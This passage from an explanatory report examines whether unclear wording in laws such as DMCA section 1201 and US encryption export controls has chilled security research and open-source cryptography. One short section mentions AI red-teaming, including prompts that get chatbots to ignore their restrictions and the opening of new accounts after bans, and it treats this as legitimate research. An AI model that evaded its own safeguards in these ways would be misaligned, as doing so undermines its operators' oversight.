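Even unpaid experts can have allegiances. Penney worked for Wikimedia's side free of charge because, he writes, he believed in the rights at stake. Salzberg wrote for the government that Wikimedia was suing. Their dispute is still useful to outsiders because the page counts are public and anyone can rerun the analysis. Outsiders can't check an anonymous collection of complaints this way, whoever compiled it.

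A survey can overstate or understate a law's effect, depending on who is missing from the replies. Suppose a campaign group sends a questionnaire to 1,000 developers, 100 reply, and 60 of those say that a law made them drop a project. The group can report 60%, but if everyone affected replied, the true share is 6%. The survey may also undercount the people affected, because some may have given up programming before it began and so not be on the mailing list, and others may be too frightened to reply. A larger sample drawn in the same way would not fix either problem.

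### A scale of evidential strength

The scale below ranks evidence by how strongly it indicates that unclear wording stopped lawful work. It does not measure how much work was lost.

| Grade | What the evidence establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stated fear | People say that a law worries them or would stop them | Whether they changed anything |
| 2. Reported change | People say that they dropped, altered or withheld particular work because of a law | Whether they did, and whether they would have done so anyway |
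| 3. Observed change | Outsiders can see the change in records, traffic or published code | Whether doubt, cost, protest or something else caused it |
| 4. Observed change traced to wording | The change follows the clarity of the text while duties and penalties stay the same, or records from the time tie it to a particular unclear phrase | How far the result applies to other people and laws |

Lewellen's account of Pharos belongs to the second grade of evidence. Outsiders can see that he has not released the program, but they have to take his word for why. His lawsuit makes his reason more believable, because people rarely sue over a worry they don't have. If a court ruled that § 1960 does not cover Pharos and he published it soon afterwards, the evidence would reach the fourth grade.

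## What has the US ban on bypassing digital locks done to independent researchers?

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, bans people from bypassing many of the digital locks on copyrighted works. Record companies and film studios wanted the ban because they feared mass copying over the internet. But copyright also covers software, and manufacturers now lock the software in cars, insulin pumps and toys. A researcher testing whether a stranger could take over a baby monitor may have to bypass such a lock, even though she has no interest in copying anything.

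### How section 1201 works

The ban's central sentence, reproduced in Duke Law's *Anti-Circumvention*, forbids anyone to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to a work" under copyright. Circumventing means decrypting a work, or removing, avoiding or otherwise getting past its lock, without the copyright owner's authority. The ban therefore doesn't apply to someone who has the owner's permission, which gives the company that sold a product some say over who may examine it.

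A separate ban prohibits making or supplying a technology that is designed mainly for circumvention, has little other commercial use, or is marketed by its supplier for circumvention. For people who publish code, this ban can matter more than the one on circumvention itself, because a short program posted to prove that a lock fails may open every other lock of the same kind.

A company can sue over a violation, and a court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention or each tool, even without proof of actual loss. A first criminal offence carries up to five years in prison, but prosecutors must show that the defendant acted wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A hobbyist who earns nothing from her work therefore has more reason to fear a lawsuit than a prosecution.

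Congress wrote several permanent but narrow exceptions into the statute, including ones for encryption research, security testing, and reverse engineering that lets one program work with another. Someone relying on the encryption exception must first try to get permission, and a court will consider whether she studies or works in the field or has suitable training or experience, which a professor can show more easily than a self-taught amateur.

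The law also allows temporary exemptions. Every three years the Copyright Office collects evidence on whether the ban interferes with lawful uses. The Librarian of Congress can then exempt particular classes of works for the next three years, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) explains. These exemptions lift only the ban on circumvention, because the statute gives the Librarian no power over the ban on tools. A researcher can therefore have a clear right to break a lock without knowing whether she may publish the program she used to break it.

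### The words that cause doubt

The definition of "effectively" in the U.S. Code's *Section 1201* suggests that breaking even a weak lock can be unlawful. A lock qualifies if, in ordinary use, it "requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment" with the copyright owner's authority. In 2000 a federal court in New York applied this definition to the encryption on DVDs and rejected the argument that the encryption was too weak to qualify.

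Later courts limited the ban but disagreed about how. In 2004 an appeals court held that a printer maker's lock-out code did not control access to the printer's software, because anyone who owned the printer could read the software from its memory. That same year, another appeals court ruled in a dispute over garage-door remotes that the statute covers only circumvention with a reasonable connection to copyright infringement. The appeals court that covers California rejected that requirement in 2010. Security research seldom infringes copyright, so whether the ban applies to a project may depend on where the company sues.

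The security-testing exception covers access to a computer "solely for the purpose of good faith testing, investigating, or correcting" a flaw, and only with the consent of the computer's owner or operator. The word "solely" is a problem because most researchers also want to publish, speak at a conference or collect a reward. A court must also consider whether the researcher used the results solely to make the owner's computer safer or shared them directly with the developer. Warning other people who bought the same device does not clearly count as either. The exception does not apply if the testing breaks any other law.

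That last condition adds to the uncertainty because many other laws might apply. In *Conducting Cybersecurity Research Legally and Ethically*, Burstein argues that researchers' main legal obstacle is working out which of many complex statutes cover a project, rather than outright prohibitions. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) has separate chapters on section 1201, ordinary copyright, contract law and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US statute against hacking.

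### Five disputes

In September 2000 a music-industry group invited the public to try to remove the digital watermarks it planned to put on recordings. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and several colleagues succeeded. They turned down the prize money, which would have bound them to secrecy, and a workshop accepted their paper. In April 2001 an industry lawyer wrote to warn them that publishing might expose them to a claim under the DMCA, and they withdrew it. They then sued for a ruling that they could publish. The industry replied that it had never intended to sue them, the team presented the paper that August, and a judge dismissed the case. The delay lasted only four months, but a letter was enough to cause it, and the sender never had to defend its reading of the statute.

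The FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, in Las Vegas in July 2001 after he spoke at a hacker conference. His employer, ElcomSoft, sold a program that removed restrictions from Adobe's electronic books, and prosecutors charged him and the company with trafficking in circumvention tools. The trial judge rejected an argument that the statute was too vague. Prosecutors set aside the charges against Sklyarov in return for his testimony, and a jury acquitted the company in December 2002. Congress meant to deter the sale of such programs, so the case is little evidence of the effects of unclear wording. But it also frightened people who sold nothing. A month after the arrest, the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson announced that he had broken an Intel system for protecting video but would not publish the details, because he travelled to the United States and feared the DMCA.

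Doubt about what the law allowed probably played a larger part in 2005, when Sony BMG was selling music CDs that installed hidden software on buyers' computers and made them vulnerable to attack. Felten and J. Alex Halderman, then a graduate student at Princeton, later told the Copyright Office that they had known of security problems with the discs but spent weeks consulting lawyers before disclosing them. Another researcher, Mark Russinovich, published first. Felten and Halderman wanted to publish, and they probably wouldn't have needed weeks of advice if they had known that the law forbade it. The Copyright Office granted an exemption for research on such discs in 2006.

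In October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America demanded that GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, remove youtube-dl, which it called a circumvention tool. Volunteers run the program, which downloads videos from YouTube and other sites. They had not chosen to withdraw it, but GitHub, which had its own liability to consider, took it down. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, replied for the developers that YouTube sends every web browser the instructions for finding a video, so the program was not breaking any lock. GitHub restored the project after about three weeks, set up a $1 million legal defence fund, and promised to side with developers when a section 1201 claim was ambiguous. The dispute was over what "effectively controls access" means in that section.

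The plaintiffs in *Green v. Department of Justice* tried to settle such questions in advance. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, sued in July 2016 because he wanted to publish a book on getting around security systems, with sample code. Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer, joined him because he wanted to sell a device for saving and editing locked video. In December 2022 a federal appeals court refused to protect Huang from prosecution while the case continued. The government conceded that the tools ban would not cover Green's book, so he no longer faced a threat he could sue over. In August 2024 the same court rejected the remaining claim, that the statute violates the First Amendment on its face, leaving Section 1201 intact. Green had waited more than six years to learn that the ban did not cover his book. The Justice Department has refused to give Lewellen a similar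 assurance.

### Asking companies for permission

Circumvention is lawful if the copyright owner authorizes it, so a researcher who is unsure of her legal position can in principle resolve the doubt by asking for permission. *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) tested this remedy. Two academics and two independent researchers, all with established reputations, wrote to 75 companies, contacting each about one product, such as a printer, a tablet or a smart-home device. Three other researchers agreed to take part but then withdrew, two because they feared retribution from companies.

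Thirty-six companies replied. Exchanges with six broke off, mostly because the company wanted a phone call and the study allowed only written contact. Of the other 30, 15 gave permission, 5 refused and 10 never gave a definite answer. Only two of the 15 agreed without conditions. Four wanted editorial control over the published report, and two required a confidentiality agreement. One company that refused said it was being asked to "waive the rights" it held under the DMCA.

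Academics got permission from 13 of 33 companies and independents from 2 of 20. These totals exclude exchanges that broke off and 16 silent companies that might never have seen the request. Only independents had contacted those 16, so excluding them raises the independents' success rate. Counting every company, academics received some reply from 30 of 38 and independents from 6 of 37.

Academic standing may not explain the whole gap. The American independent sent no follow-up letters by post, while four of the academics' replies came in response to such letters. Among the 53 companies in the final comparison, 15 of the 33 that academics contacted had a public policy on reporting flaws, compared with 3 of the 20 that independents contacted. Companies with a policy agreed somewhat more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only two researchers of each kind, one person's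 reputation could also have affected the result. Still, these differences do not easily account for such a large gap in replies.

The team also looked at whether naming the DMCA made companies less likely to grant a request. According to the paper, companies granted 7 of the 29 requests that named it and 8 of the 24 that did not. But the group sizes a few lines later imply the reverse, that 24 requests named the DMCA and 29 did not. The difference was not statistically significant either way, so the study doesn't show whether researchers should mention the law.

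A researcher who gets no reply from a company is no better off than before, and the company may now know her name and her plans. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, had told the Copyright Office that almost all software companies already had processes for working with independent researchers, but only 18 of the 53 companies had a public policy on reporting flaws.

### What researchers said they gave up

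The same team invited 1,369 people from security mailing lists to take a survey, and 110 vulnerability researchers gave usable answers. Twenty-two percent said someone had threatened them with legal action over their research, and two had been defendants in court. About half had feared legal action. Just over half of that group, roughly a quarter of the whole sample, had dropped or changed a project because of that fear.

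The survey asked about legal worries alongside four other reasons for not studying a product, such as a lack of computing equipment, to avoid leading the respondents. People were one and a half times as likely to agree strongly that legal worries had stopped them as they were with one of the other reasons. In all, 38% agreed at least somewhat that legal worries had stopped them, but the most common answer was strong disagreement.

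In written comments, more than 15 people said they had stopped working on certain targets. One "sat on a vuln [security flaw] for a decade", and another destroyed their notes. Some published anonymously.

These are reported changes, the second grade on the scale of evidential strength, and the questions covered legal action of every kind. One respondent had received a threat that cited the CFAA, and other threats involved licence terms. Some answers also seem inconsistent, since a quarter of those who said they had never feared legal action agreed that concern about it had kept them from studying a product. They may have seen avoiding a litigious company as ordinary caution rather than fear.

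Interviews published in 2018 by Joseph Lorenzo Hall and Stan Adams of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, deal more directly with how clear the law is. They spoke to twenty researchers, including some suggested by earlier interviewees, according to Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities*. Nearly half said that the DMCA was a significant legal risk, Gizmodo reported. Most of those who mentioned it were confident that they could tell when their work might involve the statute, but few were confident that they knew what it then allowed. At least one said that this uncertainty had affected decisions about DMCA-related work.

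### Whether fear fell as the exemption widened

The Librarian of Congress first adopted a general exemption for security research in 2015 and widened it in the next two rounds.

| Round | Research the exemption covered | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Consumer devices, voting machines, land vehicles, and medical implants that no patient was using | A one-year wait, except for voting machines; a "controlled environment"; no breach of any other law |
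| 2018 | Any lawfully acquired device, and other systems if their owner or operator consents | No breach of any other law |
| 2021 | The same devices and systems, even if the research breaks another law | The researcher can still face liability under the other law |

Until 2021, a researcher who broke another law also lost her exemption from section 1201 of the DMCA, so if it was unclear whether her work violated the CFAA, it was also unclear whether the exemption covered it. The 2021 revision removed that condition. In June of that year, the US Supreme Court read the CFAA more narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*, and in 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy of not charging good-faith security research under it. But the exemption still covers only work done "solely" for good-faith security research, a limit it has had from the start.

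No study has compared answers to the same questions from similar samples before and after these changes. *Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026) provides the best recent evidence. It draws on interviews with 36 researchers who had experience of legal risk in the United States or the United Kingdom, and with eight lawyers and other professionals who had together supported thousands of researchers. The 36 researchers discussed 130 projects and incidents from more than three decades. The interviews took place between November 2024 and January 2026 and totalled 54 hours, according to *Above the Parapets*, a summary by disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection of security research.

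Researchers described abandoning projects, cancelling talks, suppressing results and avoiding whole subjects. "I just bowed and pulled the talk, simple as that," one said. Some stockpiled security flaws, telling nobody what they had found. A stockpile makes its owner a target for theft and bribery, and three researchers said someone had offered them large sums for theirs. The flaws also remain unfixed, so anyone else who finds them can exploit them. Other researchers published despite the risk, and several felt a duty to report flaws, even those they had found by accident.

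Park and Thomas chose participants who had faced legal risk, so their study can show how that risk affects researchers but not how many it affects. They treat their evidence as qualitative and don't estimate how many projects the law has stopped.

In *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) report that participants mentioned contract law far more often than any other legal risk. The CFAA came second and the DMCA third, followed by defamation, the UK's Computer Misuse Act and fraud. Many products and websites have terms of service that restrict testing or forbid publishing the results. These terms can be perfectly clear, though a researcher may doubt whether a court would enforce them. If she gives up because she has agreed not to test the product, better wording in section 1201 would not change her decision.

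Participants said that the DMCA exemption had not always removed their concerns. This could be because it expires every three years, does not cover tools, and does not protect against claims under contracts or other statutes. Pisaniello and colleagues add that researchers doubt whether recent improvements in the law will last, because many rest on informal decisions or non-binding guidance.

Participants also found legal threats costly and disruptive even when the claim was weak and no lawsuit followed. One lawyer said that appearing on a client's behalf was often enough to make a company back down, but an independent researcher may not be able to afford a lawyer. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues suspected that universities shield their staff, but participants in the later study had more bad experiences than good with university lawyers. Those who had worked in both universities and industry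 generally felt better protected in industry.

A survey from the same period suggests that legal threats often fail. *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) reports on a pilot survey of 90 security researchers and 22 journalists who responded to public announcements. Among respondents who had received a legal threat, 63% did not retract or change their work.

The survey does not contradict the interviews, however. Refusing to withdraw a finished report is different from deciding not to start one, and 44% of all respondents said fear of threats had affected their work, though that figure includes fear of criminals as well as of lawsuits. The sample also leans toward people with support. Employed researchers made up 56% of it, and 73% of those who received a legal threat consulted a lawyer. Some who did retract said they had neither an employer nor a lawyer supporting them. But a preliminary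 analysis found that self-employed researchers who received legal threats were as likely as employed ones to consult a lawyer.

*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) reports a popular belief that researchers now face mostly civil claims rather than criminal charges, because the CFAA and the DMCA are applied more narrowly. The paper argues that this belief is too optimistic, since researchers who open accounts under false details to test a platform might be accused of fraud. If the paper is right, some researchers who once overestimated what the law covers now underestimate it.

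### Research on AI systems

Researchers who study AI models often try to make them misbehave, a practice called red-teaming. They may write prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its restrictions, or open new accounts after the company closes the old ones. It was unclear whether these restrictions and account closures count as locks that control access to a copyrighted work. The ban's exemption for security research did not settle this, because a chatbot that produces racist text may have no security flaw in the usual sense.

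In the 2024 round, researchers therefore asked for a separate exemption to find out whether generative AI was producing discriminatory or explicit content, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* (2024). The Copyright Office held a hearing that April and denied the request in October, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, concluded that the obstacles the researchers described came mainly from the companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201.

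The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* says that the Office, while refusing the exemption, clarified that common AI research techniques do not violate section 1201, as the researchers had also asked it to do. For researchers using those techniques, this clarification may be more useful than an exemption, because it doesn't expire after three years or require them to prove a "sole" purpose. But it is less secure than an exemption because a court need not agree with the Office's reading. It also cannot stop a company from closing a researcher's account or suing her for breach of contract, which is why some proposals for AI law include safe harbours for outside evaluation.

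The 2024 clarification left duties and penalties unchanged, so it could help isolate the effect of unclear wording. The exemptions of 2015, 2018 and 2021 can't be used this way because each also gave researchers new permission.

The Copyright Office opened its current round of exemption reviews in June 2026. Its *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists security research among the existing exemptions. On October 28, the Office announced that the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which drew serious opposition. First comments on ten proposed classes of new, expanded or contested exemptions are due on December 7, 2026, and the last replies are due in March 2027. If the Librarian agrees to the renewals, the security-research exemption will run from October 2027 to October 2030. It would come up for renewal twice during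 a five-year doctoral project begun this autumn.

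## How did export controls on encryption shape open-source cryptography?

Before the DMCA made it legally risky to break encryption, US export controls restricted people who wrote it. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and the government feared that its spread would stop American agencies from reading foreign communications. The State Department therefore listed encryption software as a munition under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), along with tanks and warplanes, so exporters needed a licence for it.

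In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which uses the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to regulate goods with both military and civilian applications. Programmers now had to apply to a different office but still needed a licence.

### How posting became exporting

The Commerce Department's rules of December 1996 defined "export" to include putting encryption software on a website that people abroad could reach, unless the poster took "precautions adequate to prevent unauthorized transfer". Giving the software to a foreign national inside the United States also counted as an export. A volunteer with a mailing list usually did not know which subscribers were foreign nationals, and she would have had to decide for herself which precautions were "adequate".

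The EAR did not control most published software, but encryption software stayed under control even after its author had made it freely available, so a developer who knew only the general rule could wrongly assume that publishing was enough. Printed books were exempt. The State Department had already made that distinction in 1994, when it let the engineer Phil Karn export a cryptography textbook but not a disk containing the book's code. The Commerce Department then made the exemption less clear by reserving the right to control printed code that a scanner could easily read. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1997), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the note on printed books "intriguing if somewhat baffling". Government lawyers conceded to her that the distinction between print and disk hindered only foreigners with less technical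 skill.

Programmers also needed a licence to give foreigners "technical assistance" intended to help them develop controlled encryption abroad. The rule added that "mere teaching or discussion" did not by itself show such an intent. That protected lecturers, but a maintainer who helped a Finnish colleague fix a bug in an encryption library went beyond teaching or discussion. Bernstein argued that the term "technical assistance" was too vague. The judge did not rule on this because she had already found the controls on which the provision depended unconstitutional.

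Export controls could apply even to a program that contained no encryption. Hecker (2000), in *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)*, explains that the rules covered software "specially designed or modified" to use encryption software. He concludes that this presumably included a program with "a hole for crypto", meaning one that could call a separate encryption library.

The main rule was much clearer than how it applied to borderline cases. The available licence exceptions covered only compiled programs, and the Commerce Department granted licences for source code only in very special circumstances. Hecker therefore saw essentially no legal way to send encryption source code abroad electronically, except to Canada. Developers who gave up on posting strong encryption had usually understood the law correctly.

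### Zimmermann, Bernstein and Junger

In June 1991 someone posted Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free encryption program, to the discussion network Usenet. Its author, Philip Zimmermann, said he had given it to friends but had not put it on the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case on January 11, 1996 (IEEE, *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation*, 1996). The prosecutor gave no reason and stressed that the law had not changed (The Irish Times, *Zimmermann case dropped*). Zimmermann's lawyer, Dubois, warned people not to conclude that exporting cryptographic software had become legal (*Dubois' email followup to Zimmermann's reaction to the investigations end*). No court decided whether posting PGP had been an export under the ITAR, or whether an author was responsible if someone else posted the program.

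In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department for permission to publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had described in a paper and in less than four pages of source code. He wanted to show that the rules made no sense. They controlled encryption but not hash functions, which reduce data to a short fingerprint, and Snuffle could turn a hash function into an encryption system. The department classified Snuffle as a munition even though the code left out the hash function and so could not encrypt anything by itself.

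The department also told Bernstein that he needed a licence to export the paper. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), it did not explain until June 1995, four months after he sued, that the paper was unrestricted. The department's answer had therefore overstated the law's reach for years. This is one of the few cases in the history of encryption controls where doubt about the rules, rather than the rules themselves, plainly hindered lawful publication.

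The courts issued several rulings in Bernstein's case and in a similar one brought by Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio:

| Ruling | What the court decided | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein*, trial court, April 1996 | Source code is speech, so the case can proceed | Both sides asked for judgment |
| *Bernstein*, trial court, December 1996 | Licensing under the ITAR violates the First Amendment | Clinton had just moved civilian encryption to Commerce |
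| *Bernstein*, trial court, August 1997 | Licensing under the EAR violates it too | The judge suspended her order during the appeal |
| *Bernstein*, appeals court, May 1999 | The trial court was right, by two votes to one | The appeals court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but never did |
| *Junger*, appeals court, April 2000 | The First Amendment protects source code | The case returned to the trial court because the rules had changed |
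| *Bernstein*, trial court, July 2003 | Bernstein lacks standing to challenge the new rules | The case closed |

The 1999 majority treated the licence requirement as a prior restraint, a rule that requires official permission before publication. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The majority wrote that Bernstein's experience showed "the enormous uncertainty that exists over the scope of the regulations", but it based its ruling on officials' unlimited discretion and the lack of safeguards, not on vagueness. It also emphasized that much software is not expressive and gave no opinion on compiled code.

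Judge Nelson dissented because he saw encryption source code mainly as a tool. He reasoned that most people who obtain it want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in the ideas it expresses. He thought Bernstein might still win a narrower challenge to how the rules applied to his own academic work.

EFF, which represented Bernstein, calls the case a landmark victory. The case helped change the rules, but the appeals court withdrew its opinion, so the opinion is not binding.

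Junger had told the court in Bernstein's case that the ITAR made him censor his own publications for fear of breaking the rules. He also worried that he might not be allowed to admit foreign students to his class on computers and the law, according to ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley 209 F.3d 481 (6th Cir. 2000)*. In June 1997 he asked Commerce about five programs and a chapter of his textbook. Commerce replied in about three weeks that the rules covered four of the programs. He could export the printed chapter, but an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained any of the controlled code. The reply gave him certainty but confirmed most of what he had feared, so clearer wording would not have let him post those four programs on his website.

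In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, held that the First Amendment protects source code. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. It added that national security can outweigh this protection, but did not decide whether it did in this case.

Bernstein continued his case against the revised rules. At a hearing in October 2002, a Justice Department lawyer said the government did not want researchers at conferences to send an email "every time they change something in an algorithm". According to Bernstein's *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003), the judge cited these assurances when she dismissed the case, and told him he could return if the government made a concrete threat. Lewellen's case over Pharos ended in the trial court for a similar reason. *The Bernstein Cryptography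 Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a law blog post, describes the government's approach as easing the rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down, and promising not to prosecute people whom the text still covered. Neither case produced a final ruling on whether the licensing rules had been constitutional, whether the later notice requirement was, or what "technical assistance" meant.

### Moving the code abroad

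While the lawsuits went on, open-source projects arranged their work so that nobody had to export encryption from the United States. OpenBSD, a free operating system run from Calgary, included strong cryptography in its standard release. The project said on its website that Canada did not significantly restrict exports of freely available encryption software, and it asked non-American cryptographers for help. Debian, a Linux-based operating system built by volunteers, put encryption packages in a separate archive called "non-US" on a server abroad. Americans could legally download from it because the law restricted exports but not imports. FreeBSD, another free operating system, kept an international copy of its encryption code in South Africa.

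Other projects removed the encryption from the software they released. MIT released a version of its login system, Kerberos, without the encryption routines or the instructions that called them, and named it "Bones". Eric Young, a programmer in Australia, wrote replacements and called the restored version "eBones". His later work became the basis of OpenSSL, a library that now protects a large share of web traffic. When Netscape published the source code of its browser in March 1998, it also removed the encryption and the hooks for adding it. Programmers outside the United States restored the encryption within about a day.

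Some authors used the exemption for print. MIT Press published the source code of PGP as a book in 1995. Two years later, supporters shipped the code of a new version to Europe in 12 volumes totaling more than 6,000 pages, and about 70 volunteers spent over 1,000 hours scanning and correcting it. This made the new version available abroad in electronic form without anyone exporting it that way from the United States.

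Readers can check these changes in release notes and old archives, and the projects named export law as the reason at the time. Most of them count as observed changes on the scale of evidential strength, but they mainly show the effect of a clear prohibition, since posting the code from the United States without a licence was unlawful. Netscape's removal of the hooks is better evidence of the effect of unclear law, because even Hecker could say only that the rules "presumably" covered them.

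The controls also affected who could contribute to open-source encryption projects. Foreigners could write encryption code and Americans could use it, but an American who sent a correction to a project abroad might be exporting. FreeS/WAN, a project to encrypt traffic between Linux computers, refused even small corrections from Americans so that US law would not apply to its code.

### From a licence to an email

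On January 14, 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department agency that then ran the controls, published an exception intended partly to "take into account the 'open source' approach to software development". Anyone could now post publicly available encryption source code without review if they emailed the government a copy or the web address by the time they posted it. They still could not knowingly send the code to countries such as Iran and North Korea. Under the rule, however, posting code for anyone to download did not count as knowingly sending it to those countries, which removed a doubt that volunteers could not have resolved themselves.

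In October 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration (2000) again revised its treatment of source code, extending the exception to compiled programs whose source was public. In September 2016 its successor, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), moved the notice requirement into section 742.15(b) of the EAR. Once the author had sent the notice, the regulations no longer applied to public source code.

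The last major change came on March 29, 2021, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the email notice requirement for public source code unless the code uses "non-standard cryptography" (*Export Administration Regulations*, 2021). BIS estimated that this would eliminate 80% of the notices about publicly available encryption software.

### What a project has to do now

After making source code public, a developer has nothing to send if the code uses only standard or otherwise published cryptography. If it uses non-standard cryptography, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* requires her to email the code's URL, or a copy of the code, to BIS and the NSA. She must send a new URL if the code moves, but she doesn't have to write each time she edits the code unless she sent a copy and the edit changes how the encryption works, in which case she must send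 a new copy.

Compiled versions are also outside the EAR if their source code qualifies. A company that builds a closed product from the same code has to assess that product separately.

The remaining doubt is about when cryptography counts as non-standard. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, quotes the definition in its guidance, *Non-Standard Cryptography*. The definition covers "proprietary or unpublished cryptographic functionality", including methods that no recognized standards body has adopted and that "have not otherwise been published". The foundation considers such cryptography rare in open-source projects because publishing the code also publishes the method.

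But if posting the code is enough to make a new method "published", the notice requirement would cover almost nothing, since it applies only to source code that is already public. A court might be reluctant to read it that way, and BIS's own estimate implies that about a fifth of the notices would still be necessary. Someone who invented a method like Snuffle today and released it first as code therefore couldn't be sure whether she had to give notice. It would be sensible for her to send the email anyway, since it takes a few minutes and needs nobody's approval. Drafters can make this kind of doubt almost harmless by requiring a simple notice instead of permission.

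Official guidance has added to the confusion. As late as June 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* told developers that public encryption source code stops being subject to the regulations only after they send the notice, without mentioning that this requirement ended for most of them in 2021. The Apache Software Foundation's *Handling cryptography within an ASF release*, last revised in May 2019, before that change, tells its projects to send a notice for each product before they add code designed to work with someone else's encryption, even if they never distribute the encryption itself.

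Individuals have sent these notices too. Magicsplat's *Export Controls (EAR) on Open Source Software* reproduces one from Ashok Nadkarni, who distributes a version of the Tcl programming language for Windows. He listed each component related to encryption, including OpenSSL, and where the government could find its source. EFF describes the old notice as "empty bureaucratic formalism", but also says publishers of open-source encryption had gone nearly two decades without harassment under the EAR.

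### Whether the work came back

Several projects brought encryption into their main releases after January 2000. FreeBSD included OpenSSL that March. Debian got advice from an export lawyer in 2001 and moved most encryption packages into its main archive for its July 2002 release. Later that year, Linux's developers added a general encryption system to the main kernel, the core of the operating system. Foreign programmers had previously maintained one separately.

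The return of encryption code to American releases is good evidence that export controls had kept it out. It cannot show how much of this was due to unclear wording, because the Commerce Department lifted the licence requirement in the same rule that clarified what counted as a knowing export. The US patent on RSA, a widely used encryption method, also expired in September 2000, which removed another reason to keep code out.

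Some cryptographic work stayed outside the United States after the government relaxed its export rules. OpenBSD remained in Canada, where its founder lived. FreeS/WAN kept refusing American contributions for years because the government could tighten the rules again. OpenSSL accepted contributions from the United States but asked contributors there to send the government a notice and a copy of each patch.

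The 2021 change did not prompt a comparable return, because by then the notice was deterring hardly anyone. The Linux Foundation's *Understanding US Export Controls and Open Source Projects (2021 Update)* (2021) presents the change as a correction to the foundation's guidance. It mainly reduced paperwork, and projects that still follow the old procedure have not had that benefit.

### The 2015 proposal on intrusion software

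In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to restrict tools for "intrusion software" because they were worried about companies selling spyware to repressive governments. On May 20, 2015, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed rules to carry out the agreement. The rules defined intrusion software as software designed to avoid monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections, and either to extract or change data or to make a program run instructions from outside. They would have required a licence to export systems for creating, operating or delivering intrusion software, or technology for developing it, to any country except Canada. They would not have covered intrusion software itself.

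Security researchers objected that the definition described much of their ordinary work. Researchers often prove that a flaw is serious by writing an exploit, a small program that uses the flaw to get past a device's protections. BIS answered that published research would remain outside the EAR. But researchers usually report a flaw privately so that the manufacturer can fix it before criminals find out, and some details may never become public. The proposal could therefore have treated immediate publication more leniently than a careful private report to a company abroad. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences.

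BIS received more than 250 comments, most of them critical, and promised in July 2015 to rewrite the proposal. It never adopted the original version. In 2017 the Wassenaar countries exempted technology that people exchange to report flaws or respond to attacks. BIS then adopted narrower controls, which took effect in March 2022 and included a licence exception for most legitimate security work.

The American proposal never became law, but the agreement behind it, the Wassenaar Arrangement, already seemed to affect some researchers in other countries. In 2015, a student at Northumbria University in England left exploits out of his dissertation, partly because of the Wassenaar rules and partly because of his university's ethics review. His account belongs to the second grade of evidence. In September 2015, Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because it was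 difficult to comply with Japan's version of the controls. Hewlett-Packard had lawyers to read the rules, so its withdrawal may reflect the cost of licences as much as any doubt about when it needed them.

### AI model weights

In January 2025 BIS used the same regulations to control the weights of AI models, the numbers that a model learns in training. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models, meaning those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The rule did not apply to published weights, because BIS judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being. Even without this exclusion, an independent developer would have been very unlikely to need a licence, because she was very unlikely to have that much computing power.

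Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the framework. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The announcement did not itself remove the text from the regulations, and it left unpublished weights under the general export rules on embargoed countries, listed recipients and weapons-related uses. Published weights are treated the same with or without the framework, because the EAR's ordinary exclusion for published technology and software covers them.

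To use that exclusion, a developer must still know what "published" means. The EAR's definition depends on whether something is available to the public without restrictions on its further distribution. Weights that anyone can download and share clearly qualify. It is less clear whether weights qualify if the developer approves each download by hand or uses a licence that forbids people to pass them on. A developer who shares weights privately with a colleague abroad, and has no plan to release them, cannot rely on the exclusion.

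## How much of the GDPR's effect on small developers came from uncertainty?

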